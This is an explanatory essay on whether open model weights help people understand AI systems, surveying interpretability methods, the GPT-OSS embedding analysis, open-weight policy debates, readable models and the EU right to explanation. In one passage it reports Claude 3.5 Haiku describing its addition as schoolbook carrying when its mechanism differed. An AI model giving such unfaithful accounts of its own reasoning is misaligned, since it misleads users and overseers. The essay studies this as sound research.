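| Compare models | Only in principle | Enough |
| Explain behaviour by studying outputs | Only in principle | Enough |
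| Explain behaviour by studying the mechanism | Not enough | Sometimes enough |

"Only in principle" means that a closed model would be adequate if its provider fixed the problems, for example by keeping old versions available and guaranteeing that they had not changed. Michaelov and colleagues know of no provider that does this.

The "sometimes" in the last row covers questions about where a mechanism came from. To learn whether a model picked up a belief from a particular set of documents, researchers need the training data. To learn when an ability appeared, they need checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved during training. To test whether a feature is an accident of the random starting values, they need several training runs with different starts, which requires either the training code or a developer who has already done the runs. The SmolLM models, like Pythia and OLMo, come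 with data, code and checkpoints. *Tracing the Data Trail* (Hohensinner, Mutlu and colleagues, 2026) notes that a model's parameters contain no links back to the text behind them, so researchers need both the parameters and the text to study where a model stores what it took from a source.

The table slightly overstates what open weights make possible. Michaelov and colleagues concede that scores can mislead if the training data included the test questions, and someone with only the weights usually can't rule that out. So even measuring what a model does may require the training data if the aim is to show that the model can handle unfamiliar problems.

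Researchers also need computers powerful enough to run the model. Michaelov and colleagues point to two public services, the National Deep Inference Fabric in the United States and its European counterpart, which let researchers study the internal states of widely used open-weight models for free. A harder limitation is that studying the weights of an open model such as OLMo does not directly explain why a closed model such as ChatGPT gave a certain answer.

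### What the GPT-OSS weights gave away

In 2025, an outsider learned something about a closed model from the published weights of another. OpenAI had released GPT-OSS with a model card, *gpt-oss*, that briefly describes the training data. It mentions trillions of tokens of text, focused on science, coding and general knowledge and filtered to remove harmful content, but doesn't list the sources.

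Finke (2025), in *What GPT-oss leaks about OpenAI's training data*, looked at the embeddings, the table that holds a row of numbers for each of about 200,000 tokens. He computed the length of every row, which is the square root of the sum of the squares of its numbers. About 936 rows were very short. Finke's explanation is weight decay, a common part of training that shrinks weights slightly at every step. If a token never occurs in the training text, nothing counteracts the shrinkage, and

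length after n steps = starting length × (1 − rate of shrinkage)ⁿ.

In principle, an outsider who knew the other quantities could even work out how many steps the training took.

Finke found Chinese phrases of the kind that spam and pornographic websites use among the longest rows for tokens outside the basic English character set. Each phrase was a single token, so a model receives it without the separate characters and could learn its meaning only if the token appeared in the training data. Finke took the 50 Chinese tokens with the longest rows and asked several GPT-5 and GPT-OSS models, four times for each token, to translate it and name its language. The models recognised some of the tokens, including a sexually explicit one, and failed on many others. Claude 4, which he used as a control, always answered correctly, so the phrases themselves were not obscure. Finke concluded that the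 recognised phrases had been in the training data of both families, although OpenAI has never published GPT-5's weights.

Readers objected that many things affect the length of a row, and that the argument from weight decay depends on unverified details. For instance, if the model also uses this table for its output, every training step adjusts every row, whether or not the token occurs. This is a serious objection to estimating the number of steps. It is a weaker objection to the conclusion about the phrases, which rests on the models' translations, because Finke used the lengths only to choose which tokens to ask about.

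But that also means the finding depended only partly on the weights. The list of tokens was already public, and anyone could have put the questions to GPT-5 through the API. Finke claims only that having the weights made the search easier. He also could not show where the phrases came from. The models did better on phrases that appeared more often on GitHub, a site where programmers share code (the rank correlation was 0.448), but those phrases may be more common everywhere. The case is good evidence that outsiders will find things in a weight file that its developer did not mention, but it is no evidence that they can explain how the model reaches an answer.

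### The open-weight letter of July 2026

The best-known recent statement in favour of open weights is Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), a letter urging the American government not to restrict open-weight models. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) reported that Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, Google, OpenAI and dozens of other companies signed it in July 2026. The letter was a response to the release of Kimi K3, a cheap Chinese open-weight model that came close to the best American ones. By 3 August it had more than 270 signatories, including EleutherAI and the interpretability company Goodfire. It argues mainly for benefits other than interpretability: wider access to AI, more competition and freedom for customers from dependence on one supplier.

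On safety, the signatories say that closed models can "fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect". They argue that open weights let a broad community examine how models behave, find vulnerabilities and develop safeguards. They cite open-source software as proof that "transparency can be more secure than obscurity". The comparison is weaker than it sounds, because nobody can yet read a weight file as programmers read source code. The signatories write of examining models' behaviour and do not promise that anyone will be able to explain it.

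Anthropic did not sign. In a reply on Anthropic's website, Amodei called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "a public good" and listed researchers among those who benefit. He disputed that open weights "necessarily make it easier to develop safeguards", and wanted testing before release to settle such questions. Anthropic keeps its own weights private, and many of the signatories sell chips or services to people who run open models, so both sides have a stake in the outcome. People who have the weights can also remove a model's safeguards and use it for cyberattacks or worse. That risk matters when deciding whether to publish, but it doesn't affect whether publication helps anyone understand the model.

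### Partial openness and private access

Supporters of fuller disclosure worry that weights alone can pass for openness. *Beyond the Binary* warns that calling an AI model open often overstates how transparent it is. Stanford HAI's *Open-Weight Models Aren't Enough* (2026) calls for "truly open source" models for science and society. In *Who gets to understand AI*, the Allen Institute (Ai2) presents its own releases of data, code and checkpoints as going further than open weights. With GPT-OSS, for example, Finke had to infer from row lengths and quizzes what he could have read in a list of sources. This is a reason to publish more, but the weights are still useful for the questions they can answer. The danger is that a regulator or customer accepts them and stops asking for the rest.

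A stronger objection is that interpretation requires access, and publication is only one way of providing it. Anthropic found its millions of features in Claude 3 Sonnet, whose weights it has never released. A developer could also admit auditors privately, under a contract that forbids copying. They might have access to more than the public gets with an open-weight model, including the training data, the checkpoints and the staff who ran the training. Private access looks better than publication for deciding whether a particular model is fit for release.

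Private access does much less for science in general. The developer chooses the auditors, sets the length of their visit and may have a say in what they publish. Few people can take part, so somebody in Ventris's position would probably be left out. When auditors report that a mechanism explains a certain behaviour, no other group can repeat the experiment unless the developer gives them access too.

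As a compromise, developers could keep the weights private but let researchers record and alter activations remotely, as the two public services already do for open models. Researchers could then run many of the experiments described above, and other groups could repeat them if the developer also kept old versions running. Michaelov and colleagues know of no closed model whose internal states are available to its users.

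## The view that weights are a program that can be reverse-engineered

Recording and altering a model's activations is useful only if somebody can work out what they mean. Some researchers expect to manage this because engineers already reverse-engineer compiled programs. Compiling discards the comments and most of the names, but engineers can often work out what a program does from the machine code alone. Neel Nanda's *A Comprehensive Mechanistic Interpretability Explainer & Glossary* defines mechanistic interpretability as reverse-engineering neural networks from their learned weights into algorithms that people can understand.

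In *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases* (2022), Chris Olah of Anthropic compares a neural network in detail to a compiled computer program. The weights correspond to the program, the architecture to the processor that runs it, and the activations to the contents of the computer's memory. A neuron, or a feature's direction, corresponds to a variable, a place in memory that holds one thing, such as a customer's age. On this view, the weights are opaque because nobody has yet found the variables, and better tools could change that.

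Olah's argument for optimism compares a language model to an operating system. Engineers understand an operating system through its code, which is a finite description of what it does with every input, rather than by trying every input. Nobody can try every possible input to a language model, but its weights are also a finite, though very long, description of what it does.

Olah accepts, however, that reverse engineering depends on splitting the activations into pieces that people can understand separately, and that polysemantic neurons make this hard. He also warns against expecting short explanations, because he expects the work to be at least as hard as reverse-engineering a large, complicated program. So the view relies on the empirical claim that training produces something like variables and that researchers can find them.

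### A network that adds on a circle

Researchers have come closest to fully reverse-engineering a network with one that does a single kind of arithmetic. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a small transformer, the architecture language models use. In a transformer, attention layers move information between tokens, and layers of neurons process it. This one had a single layer of each kind, with 512 neurons and a little over 220,000 weights in total. Its task was to add two numbers from 0 to 112 and give the remainder after division by 113. For example, 70 + 60 is 130, so the answer is 17.

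There are 12,769 pairs of such numbers, and the network trained on 30% of them. It soon memorised those but got most of the others wrong. After about 10,000 rounds of training, it began to get nearly all the others right. This delayed improvement is called grokking. By then the network must have learned some general method, and Nanda and colleagues wanted to identify it.

They found that the network places the numbers around a circle and adds them by rotation, as people do when they work out that three hours after ten o'clock is one o'clock. The number n gets the angle w·n, where

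```
w = k × 360° ÷ 113
```

and k is a whole number called the frequency. The network's embeddings hold the cosine and sine of this angle, which are the coordinates of a point on the circle. The network used five frequencies, with k equal to 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

It has to get from the angles of a and b to the angle of their sum. The attention layer and the neurons do this by approximating two identities from school trigonometry:

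```
cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)·cos(wb) − sin(wa)·sin(wb)
sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa)·cos(wb) + cos(wa)·sin(wb)
```

The output weights then give every candidate answer c a score, using a third identity:

```
cos(w(a+b−c)) = cos(w(a+b))·cos(wc) + sin(w(a+b))·sin(wc)
```

A cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when the angle is zero or a whole number of turns. If c is the right answer, then a + b − c is either 0 or 113, and w × 113 is exactly k turns. So the right answer scores 1, and every other candidate scores less.

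Take 70 + 60 at the frequency 14, where each step of one is 44.6 degrees. After whole turns are left out, 70 is at 242.1 degrees, with cosine −0.468 and sine −0.884, and 60 is at 156.1 degrees, with cosine −0.914 and sine 0.405. The identities give

```
cosine of the sum = 0.428 + 0.358 = 0.786
sine of the sum   = 0.808 − 0.189 = 0.619
```

These are the cosine and sine of 38.2 degrees, the angle of 17. The score of 17 is therefore 0.786² + 0.619², which is 1 apart from rounding.

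But one frequency is not enough. Eight steps of 44.6 degrees come to almost a full turn, so the wrong answer 25 scores 0.998, and a little noise could make it win. The network gets round this by adding up the scores from all five frequencies. If they count equally, which is roughly true of the real network, the totals are as follows:

| Candidate | k = 14 | k = 35 | k = 41 | k = 42 | k = 52 | Total |
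|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 5.00 |
| 18 | 0.71 | −0.37 | −0.65 | −0.69 | −0.97 | −1.97 |
| 25 | 1.00 | −0.99 | 0.82 | 0.99 | −0.42 | 1.40 |
| 33 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.34 | 0.94 | −0.65 | 2.59 |

No wrong answer does better than 33, which ties with 1, so the right answer wins by a wide margin.

### How Nanda and colleagues tested the account

Neuroscience methods misled researchers about a microprocessor, and a neat explanation of a network can be wrong too. Nanda and colleagues therefore tested theirs by removing frequencies from the network's output scores. The loss got much worse when they removed any one of the five, but not when they removed any other single frequency. Removing everything except the five cut the loss by 70%, presumably because the rest was noise.

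They also removed from the neurons' activations the ten directions that carry the cosines and sines of the five frequencies. The loss rose to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 a network would get by giving all 113 answers equal probability. When they replaced the network's scores with a weighted sum of the five cosines, the loss was lower than the original network's.

This is about as good as an explanation of a trained network gets. It predicts the answer to every input, and removing the parts it describes makes the network fail. It is still not quite complete, because the formula accounts for 95% of the variation in the output scores, and 79 of the 512 neurons could not be described as working mainly with one frequency.

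Knowing the method also let them detect gradual learning that the network's answers did not reveal. They took copies of the network from different stages of training, removed the five frequencies and measured the loss on the training examples. Removing the frequencies should hardly affect a network that had only memorised those examples. Between about round 1,400 and round 9,400, the removal increased the loss by steadily larger amounts, so the network was already coming to depend on the circle, although it still performed poorly on new pairs. The sudden improvement on new pairs came afterwards, as training removed the remaining memorised answers.

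### The Clock and the Pizza

Nanda and colleagues found broadly similar results in networks with other sizes and other prime numbers. *Low Rank and Sparse Fourier Structure in Recurrent Networks* (2025) later reported that a different architecture, a recurrent network, which processes its inputs one after another, learned the same kind of method. Altering the weights confirmed that the network's accuracy depended on the frequencies. These results might suggest that networks simply discover this algorithm.

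Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) showed in *The Clock and the Pizza* that networks trained on the same task often learn different methods. The researchers trained networks to add modulo 59 and called the method described above the Clock. It requires multiplying the cosine of one input by the cosine of the other, which attention makes easy. When they fixed the attention so that it no longer depended on the input, the network still learned to add and still put the numbers on circles, but it used another method, which they called the Pizza.

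On an ordinary clock face, the Pizza would add two numbers by finding the point halfway between their positions on the rim. For 10 and 3, which add up to 1 on a clock, this point lies in the direction halfway between 12 and 1, as it does for 11 and 2 and for 12 and 1. For 9 and 4, which also add up to 1, it lies in the opposite direction. Every pair with the sum 1 therefore has its halfway point on one line through the centre, and each other sum has its own line. The network only has to work out which line the point is on, or which pair of thin slices it falls in, and ReLU neurons can do this without multiplying the inputs.

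The method fails for numbers on opposite sides of the circle, because their halfway point is the centre whatever their sum. On a clock, 12 and 6 have the same halfway point as 1 and 7, but the first pair adds up to 6 and the second to 8. With 59 numbers, no two are exactly opposite, but some come close, and the network's scores for those pairs are low. The network compensates by using several circles in which different pairs are nearly opposite. In the experiment, it got 32.8% of sums right with one circle and 91.4% with three.

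Both kinds of network can answer every sum correctly, but Zhong and colleagues could tell them apart by computing gradients. The Pizza uses only the average of the two inputs, so a small change to either has the same effect on the output, which is not generally true of the Clock. The two effects were 99% similar in a Pizza network and 33% similar in a Clock network. Some networks seemed to mix the methods. Which method a network learned depended on how much it could use attention and how wide its layers were.

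This supports the idea that weights contain algorithms, since people identified a second one that nobody had described before. But it also shows that explaining one network does not explain similar ones. The two methods do not cover most cases. Only 34% of the one-layer networks that learned the task had embeddings that formed clean circles, and among networks with two to four layers, between 6% and 12% did. The others had embeddings shaped like lines or more complicated curves, and Zhong and colleagues left a detailed analysis of them to future work.

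### Recovering features with sparse autoencoders

In the addition network, most neurons worked with a single frequency, which made them fairly easy to describe. Most neurons in a language model are polysemantic, probably because of superposition, so researchers try to recover the features before they look for algorithms. The sparse autoencoder is a standard tool for recovering features.

The hidden layer of this second network is usually much wider than the layer it describes, and each hidden unit stands for one possible feature. In its common form, it does the following with a list of activations x:

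```
f = ReLU(E·x + e)
r = D·f + d
loss = |x − r|² + λ·(f1 + f2 + f3 + …)
```

The matrix E and the biases e turn the activations x into f, the strengths of the features. The matrix D holds an arrow for each feature. Multiplying each arrow by its feature's strength, then adding up the results and the bias d, gives r, a reconstruction of x. The first part of the loss is the reconstruction error, which measures how far r is from x. The second is the sparsity penalty, which grows with the total strength of the features. Researchers choose λ to balance the two. They also limit the length of the arrows, because otherwise training could reduce the penalty by making the strengths tiny and the arrows long.

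The pentagon in which two neurons represent five features, A to E, shows why the penalty matters. Suppose A and B are both present at full strength. Strengths of 1, 1, 0, 0 and 0 rebuild the activations perfectly. Strengths of 1.2, 1.2, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.2 do too, because the five arrows of a regular pentagon cancel out when added in equal amounts. The penalty is 2λ for the true description and 3λ for the false one, so training favours the true one.

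When only A and C are present, the penalty is 0.62λ for describing them as a weaker B and 2λ for describing them correctly, so the autoencoder would wrongly identify B as present.

After training the autoencoder, people look at the texts in which a feature is most active and name the feature based on them, for example "Texas". Researchers disagree about whether these features are real parts of the model or partly products of the autoencoder.

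### Attribution graphs

A list of active features, like a list of a program's variables and their current values, doesn't show how one value leads to another. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic presented a method for tracing these connections. They trained a relative of the sparse autoencoder, called a cross-layer transcoder, to predict the output of each layer of neurons from the incoming activations. A feature that reads from one layer can contribute to the output of every later layer. The loss again combines a reconstruction error with a sparsity penalty, summed over all the layers.

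They could then build a replacement model, in which the features do the work of the neurons. It was only a rough copy. In tests on a small 18-layer model, the replacement's most likely next token matched the original's half the time, on prompts that excluded the easiest cases. To study a single prompt, they therefore added error terms that made up the difference exactly, and kept the attention patterns as they were in the original model. With those fixed, the influence of one feature on another becomes simple multiplication:

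```
contribution of s to t = activation of s × weight from s to t
```

The contributions arriving at a feature add up to its total input. An attribution graph draws these contributions as arrows, running from the words of the prompt through the features to the model's output. Even a short prompt can produce millions of arrows. A computer program removes the arrows that matter least, which typically cuts the number of features to a tenth and loses about 20% of the behaviour explained. People then group similar features by hand.

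The graph describes the replacement model, which could reach the same output as the original by different steps. Its makers therefore use the graph to form hypotheses, which they test on the original model. For the prompt about the capital of the state containing Dallas, the graph led from "Dallas" to "Texas" to "Austin". Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, then suppressed the Texas features in the original model and activated those for California. The model answered "Sacramento", as expected if it was using the state to find the capital. They also found that Dallas features promoted "Austin" directly, so the model used both the two-step route and a direct one.

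### How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds

Lindsey and colleagues applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. In one case, the model added 36 and 59 along parallel paths. One path estimated the size of the answer, with features for "about 36" and "about 60" leading to a feature for "the sum is about 92". Another dealt only with the last digits, with features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 leading to one for "the sum ends in 5". The model answered 95, which is the number ending in 5 closest to 92.

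Ameisen and colleagues checked this by interfering with individual features. When they suppressed the feature for the final 6, the model answered 98, as if it had added 9 to 9 but kept its estimate of the sum's size. Suppressing the feature for the final 9 should likewise have given 92, but the model answered 91. They advise taking the exact digits "with a grain of salt". The results still support the division into two paths, because interfering with the last digits left the estimate mostly intact.

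When the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, it wrote that it had added 6 and 9, carried the 1 and then added the tens. This is the method taught in schools, but the graph had shown a different one. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to explain addition from people's explanations in its training text, while a separate process taught it to add. Anyone who accepted its explanation would have been misled about how it adds, and could not have discovered the mistake from its answers.

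They also found the feature for adding a 6 and a 9 in text that contained no explicit sums. It was active when the model was about to predict the year of an article in volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal was founded in 1960, so the year of volume 36 is 1959 plus 36, or 1995. When they replaced the feature with the one for adding 9 and 9, the prediction changed to 1998. People reading only the model's text would probably not have guessed that it was using addition to complete a citation.

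The weights contain procedures that people can describe and test, but these are less orderly than the ones programmers write. Ameisen and colleagues describe the model as using "several intermediate heuristics rather than a coherent procedural program", and hardly any feature represented the whole answer until the last few layers. If most of a model is like this, people might find all its features and still have a description too long and untidy to follow. Lindsey and colleagues report that their most consistent finding was the "massive complexity" behind responses to even fairly simple prompts.

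The researchers estimate that the graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published cases are successes, and the researchers say even those capture only a small fraction of what the model was doing. The estimate is a judgement about prompts they chose, so it does not mean they understand a quarter of the model.

The failures have several causes. The graphs take the attention patterns as given, so they can miss the important step. When the model correctly chose option B for the year the Second World War ended, the graph traced the answer to features for text that follows the letter B, but did not show how the model had recognised 1945 as correct. In another case, a user used scrambled spelling to ask for malicious software, and the model refused. Nearly everything in the graph for the scrambled words was an error term, so the researchers could not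 trace the source of the refusal. Graphs also normally leave out inactive features, but a model may give an answer because something suppressed a feature that would have prevented that answer.

### Words that a model is ready to use

In July 2026, Anthropic published a different way of reading activations. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, ask which words a pattern of activations makes the model more likely to write, either immediately or later in the text. Their tool is the Jacobian lens. For each layer, it measures how a small change in the activations would alter the final layer's activations, and averages this over many positions in a thousand sample texts:

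```
J = average of (change in final activations ÷ change in this layer's activations)
word scores = U · normalise(J · h)
```

Here h is the list of activations being read, and U is the matrix the model itself uses to turn its final activations into scores for words. Averaging matters because the effect in a single text combines what the activations generally dispose the model to write with how the model uses them in that text. The result is a ranked list of the model's vocabulary, so nobody has to invent names for features.

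When Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and introspect deeply, it wrote only the numbers. But as it counted, the lens gave words such as "halfway" and "done", along with "thoughts" and "consciousness". They report that the lens also showed that the model had detected a bug in some code and identified a protein's function from its sequence.

Lists like these are easy to over-interpret, so their experiments matter more. When they suppressed the activations the lens can read, the model still wrote fluently and understood its input, but it had trouble with more complex reasoning. They also trained a model to state ethical principles when interrupted and asked to reflect. Its behaviour improved even without interruptions, and words such as "honest" began to appear in the lens. Removing those representations undid most of the improvement. This is good evidence that the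 model uses at least some of what the lens displays.

Gurnee and colleagues compare these representations with the global workspace, a theory of how the human brain makes some information available for speech and reasoning while most of its work goes unnoticed. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) gives the example of posture, which the brain adjusts without the person being aware of it. The neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache discuss the comparison in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace* (2026). Gurnee and colleagues take no position on whether the model has experiences, and the lens is equally useful whether or not it does.

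In Olah's comparison, the lens shows the values of some variables but not the instructions that act on them. It is limited to concepts that correspond to a single token, although Gurnee and colleagues describe extensions to longer phrases. Its readings are mostly meaningless in the first third of the model, and it cannot read most of the model's features.

### What researchers needed besides the weights

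All of these researchers needed to run the model on inputs as well as have its weights. Ameisen and colleagues found out why when they tried using the weights alone. Their transcoder gives a fixed weight between any two features, which should show how the features interact in general. But millions of features share the same activations, so nearly all of them have some connection, and many of the largest weights join features that are never active together. For example, the feature for naming a game had strong connections to features with no clear relation to games. Far more of the connections made sense once the researchers combined the weights with records of which features were active at the same time. Compiled programs also contain code that never runs, but usually not on this scale.

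Nanda and colleagues could check their explanation on all 12,769 possible sums, but researchers studying a language model can test only a sample of possible prompts. An explanation that holds for every prompt they try may therefore fail on others.

Researchers also needed ideas about what they might find. They recognised the addition network's method because the trigonometric identities were already known. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) notes that this kind of analysis is specific to modular addition. *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) says that exact analysis would be difficult for some other operations on remainders, partly because there is no known formula to look for. Even for addition, *Fourier Circuits in Neural Networks and Transformers* (2024) says that fully understanding how transformers do it remains challenging,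 particularly in theory. Attribution graphs help because they can suggest steps that nobody had in mind. Lindsey and colleagues say that several of their findings surprised them.

Finally, the work is laborious. Nanda and colleagues needed a great deal of manual effort for one small network. With attribution graphs, an experienced person usually takes one to two hours to get the overall picture of one prompt, plus time for experiments to check it. At two hours each, a thousand prompts would take one person about a year, working full time. Someone must first train the transcoder, which for Claude 3.5 Haiku had up to 30 million features and still left a reconstruction error of about 22%.

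So researchers can explain nearly everything about some very small networks, but only selected parts of what large ones do. Nobody has yet explained a large model as thoroughly as the addition network, so these successes are compatible with the opacity being temporary but do not establish it.

The view gives a reason to publish weights that does not depend on today's tools. Outsiders can already use these methods on open-weight models, and the public website Neuronpedia offers Jacobian lens readings for some of them. If better methods arrive in ten years, anyone with a copy of a published model will be able to apply them, even if its developer stopped using it long before.

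## The view that people need something other than weights

Some critics think that publishing weights meets the wrong need. Attribution graphs and sparse autoencoders are tools for specialists. Someone whose bank has turned her down for a loan can't use them, and a diagram of a model's features would not tell her whether the bank treated her fairly. These critics would rather have models simple enough to read, explanations of particular decisions, or records of how a developer built and tested a system. The public doesn't need a neural network's weights for any of these, but explanations and records are hard to rely on unless somebody has access to the model.

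### Rule lists in place of black boxes

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argues that people who make high-stakes decisions should not use a black box and then try to explain it. They should use a model that they can read in the first place. Her main example in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) is predicting whether the police will arrest a released prisoner again. American courts widely use a commercial tool called COMPAS for this when they decide on bail and parole. It takes in more than 130 factors, and its maker keeps the calculation secret. Rudin compares it with a list of rules that an algorithm called CORELS derived from Florida data. In slightly different words, it goes:

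```
1. Male, aged 18 to 20                   → arrest within two years
2. Aged 21 to 23, 2 or 3 past offences   → arrest
3. More than 3 past offences             → arrest
4. Everyone else                         → no arrest
```

The first rule that fits a person determines the prediction. Rudin reports that the list of rules and COMPAS had similar rates of correct and mistaken predictions on data from Broward County, Florida.

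Anyone can apply this list in a few seconds and find its faults by reading it. For a woman with three past offences, the list predicts no arrest at 19, because none of the first three rules fits her. It predicts arrest at 22, when the second rule fits, and no arrest again at 24, although only her age has changed. A defence lawyer would have a good objection to put to a judge here, and could also object that the list predicts arrest for a 19-year-old man with a clean record because of his age and sex.

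CORELS finds the list that minimises

score = share of training cases predicted wrongly + λ × number of rules

where λ is the price of an extra rule. If λ is 0.01, another rule is worth having only if it corrects the prediction for at least one case in a hundred. The number of possible lists is enormous, but CORELS found the best one for the Florida data in under a minute. The penalty in a sparse autoencoder simplifies the description of a finished model, whereas this one simplifies the model itself.

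Rudin objects mainly to one common method of explaining black boxes, in which researchers train a second, simpler model to imitate the first and present the imitation as an explanation. The imitation cannot be completely faithful, because a perfect imitation that people could follow would make the original unnecessary. If the two models agree on 90% of cases, the explanation is wrong about the other 10%, and a defendant cannot know whether his case is one of them.

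An imitation that always agreed with the original might still reach its answers differently, as the two trained exclusive-or networks did. In Rudin's data, age and criminal record are correlated with race, so an imitation could predict a tool's outputs from race even if the tool never used race. She thinks the news organisation ProPublica overlooked this when it built a simple model of COMPAS and accused COMPAS itself of depending on race. Her criticism is about how COMPAS works, and does not show that its errors fall equally on black and white defendants.

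The same objection applies to attribution graphs. Researchers can answer it by testing a graph on the original model, but a defendant or judge lacks the access to do that.

COMPAS is a poor example for people who think publication achieves little, because its opacity comes from secrecy, which publication would remove. Experts designed it by hand, and Rudin says its documentation indicates that people could interpret it if its maker disclosed it. Publication might also expose ordinary mistakes. If clerks mistype one entry in a hundred, about 73% of forms with 130 entries will contain at least one error, and a defendant who can't see the calculation can't tell whether an error affected his score.

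### Whether readable models are less accurate

Rudin calls it a myth that accurate models have to be hard to read, though many researchers assume they do. Her claim is strongest for data in tables whose columns mean something to people, such as age or number of past offences. She says simple and complicated methods often do about equally well on such data once it is properly prepared.

She gives an example from her own work on predicting failures in New York's electricity grid. On a fixed set of data, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1%. Being able to interpret the results helped her team correct problems in the data and discover false assumptions about where it came from, which improved the predictions significantly. In that project, the more readable models were ultimately the most accurate.

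The case is much weaker for text and images, where a single token or pixel means little by itself. Rudin accepts that deep learning greatly improved computer vision, though she thinks designers can build some kinds of interpretability into vision models without losing accuracy. Nobody has a short list of rules that can translate Greek or write a computer program. Her advice is therefore useful to a parole board, but it doesn't help someone decide whether to trust a chatbot.

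Rudin suggests that governments could ban black boxes from certain high-stakes decisions when an equally accurate readable model exists. Under a milder rule, organisations that introduce a black box would have to report how accurate readable methods are on the same task. This seems the better place to start, because it would replace a general argument about accuracy with a figure for each case.

The German credit agency Schufa is replacing its scoring model with a more readable one. Its scores affect whether people get loans and flats, and critics long called its scoring a black box. According to dpa-AFX's *Wie entsteht mein Schufa-Score* (2026), it introduced a new score in March 2026 that adds up points for twelve criteria, such as the age of a person's oldest bank contract and whether she has failed to make payments, to give a total between 100 and 999. Schufa plans to abolish the old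 system by the end of 2028. Comparing how well the two scores predict unpaid bills would be a useful test of Rudin's claim.

### Transformers made mostly of zeros

Researchers at OpenAI tried to make language models themselves more readable by training transformers in which most weights are zero (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025, *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*). They started with an ordinary, or dense, network. After each training step, they kept the weights furthest from zero in every matrix and set the rest to zero, gradually reducing the number they kept. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. A neuron in such a model has few connections, so a reader has fewer to trace, and the model is less able to spread one concept over many neurons.

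Gao and colleagues trained the models on Python code and tested them on 20 simple tasks, each with two possible continuations, such as ending quoted text with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they looked for the smallest circuit, or set of connected parts, that could still do the task when every other part was fixed at its average activation. The circuits were about 16 times smaller in a sparse model than in a dense model that predicted code equally well. Disabling only the parts in the circuit made the model much worse at the task, so the model relied on them.

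The circuit for quotation marks has nine connections. In an early layer, one neuron is active at any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. Later, an attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's signal to the place where the quotation has to end. The sign of that signal determines which mark the model writes. This circuit is nearly as easy to follow as the hand-made exclusive-or network, although it came from training.

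Another circuit determines whether a list in the code needs one closing bracket or two. It marks each opening bracket and averages the marks over all the text so far, so a high average indicates a list inside another list. Gao and colleagues predicted that this method would fail on long lists, because two opening brackets give an average of 0.2 among ten tokens but only 0.04 among fifty. The model did close long nested lists wrongly, and so did dense models of similar ability. The researchers could also make the model add an extra closing bracket by putting an unmatched opening bracket in a comment before the list. Predicting unseen errors is a harder test of an explanation than fitting known behaviour.

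Making a model of a given size sparser makes it worse at predicting code. Gao and colleagues improved both readability and performance by using a larger model with the same number of non-zero weights, but they had trouble keeping models readable beyond tens of millions of such weights. Sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing to train and run as dense models of the same ability. Gao and colleagues think that models of this kind are unlikely ever to match the most capable ones. So the trade-off between readability and performance that Rudin disputes for tabular data does exist for language models, at least with this method.

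The sparse models are not fully readable either. Gao and colleagues chose three circuits that looked simple and spent about a day working out each one by hand. The six main channels in the bracket circuit have 283 connections to the rest of the network, and they doubt that anyone could easily trace the circuit without examples of the task. In the harder tasks, some concepts were still spread over several parts that also did other jobs.

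Gao and colleagues published the weights of their sparse models. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) examines one of these models and reports that a substantial fraction of its non-zero weights can be explained individually. This was not true of Pythia-70m, a small dense model included for comparison. Publishing weights therefore seems to help people understand a model more when its developer has trained it to be interpretable.

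The sparse models might also help people understand dense ones. In a preliminary experiment, Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model alongside a dense one, with "bridges" that translate each model's activations into the other's. They altered the part of the sparse model that records the type of quotation mark, translated the change, and applied it to the dense model, which became much more likely to write the other kind of mark. A similar test, on whether a line of code should end in a colon, had a weaker effect.

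### A refused phone contract

A person affected by a model's decision may want something other than the model itself, even if the model is perfectly readable. A mobile phone company in Austria refused to give a customer a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had found her not creditworthy. Article 15(1)(h) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, lets people subject to such decisions ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved". The customer complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered the agency to give her that information. The agency went to court, claiming that its method was a trade secret.

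In 2019 an Austrian court ruled that the agency had not told her enough. It had given her a score and said that it gave certain social and demographic data equal weight. The information also made her credit look very good, which contradicted the refusal. The customer then had to go to another court in Vienna to get the ruling enforced. That court asked an expert what the agency would have to disclose, and the expert listed four things:

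- the personal data that the agency had used
- the mathematical formula behind the score
- the value that the agency had given her for each factor
- the ranges within which different data count as the same value.

So that she could check this information, the agency would also have to give her a list of scores calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers. If the agency had used a neural network, its weights would have corresponded roughly to the second item.

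The Vienna court asked the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) what the law required. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, decided on 27 February 2025, the CJEU held that Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR gives people "a genuine right to an explanation" of how an automated system reached a decision about them. The explanation must cover the procedure and principles that the company actually applied to their data. The court reasoned that people need to understand the reasons for an automated decision to properly exercise their right to contest it under Article 22(3).

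The court held that a company cannot meet this duty by handing over a complex mathematical formula or a detailed description of every step, because neither is concise and intelligible. If the formula behind a credit score does not count as an explanation, a file of several billion weights would not either. But somebody may still need the formula to check whether the company's explanation is true.

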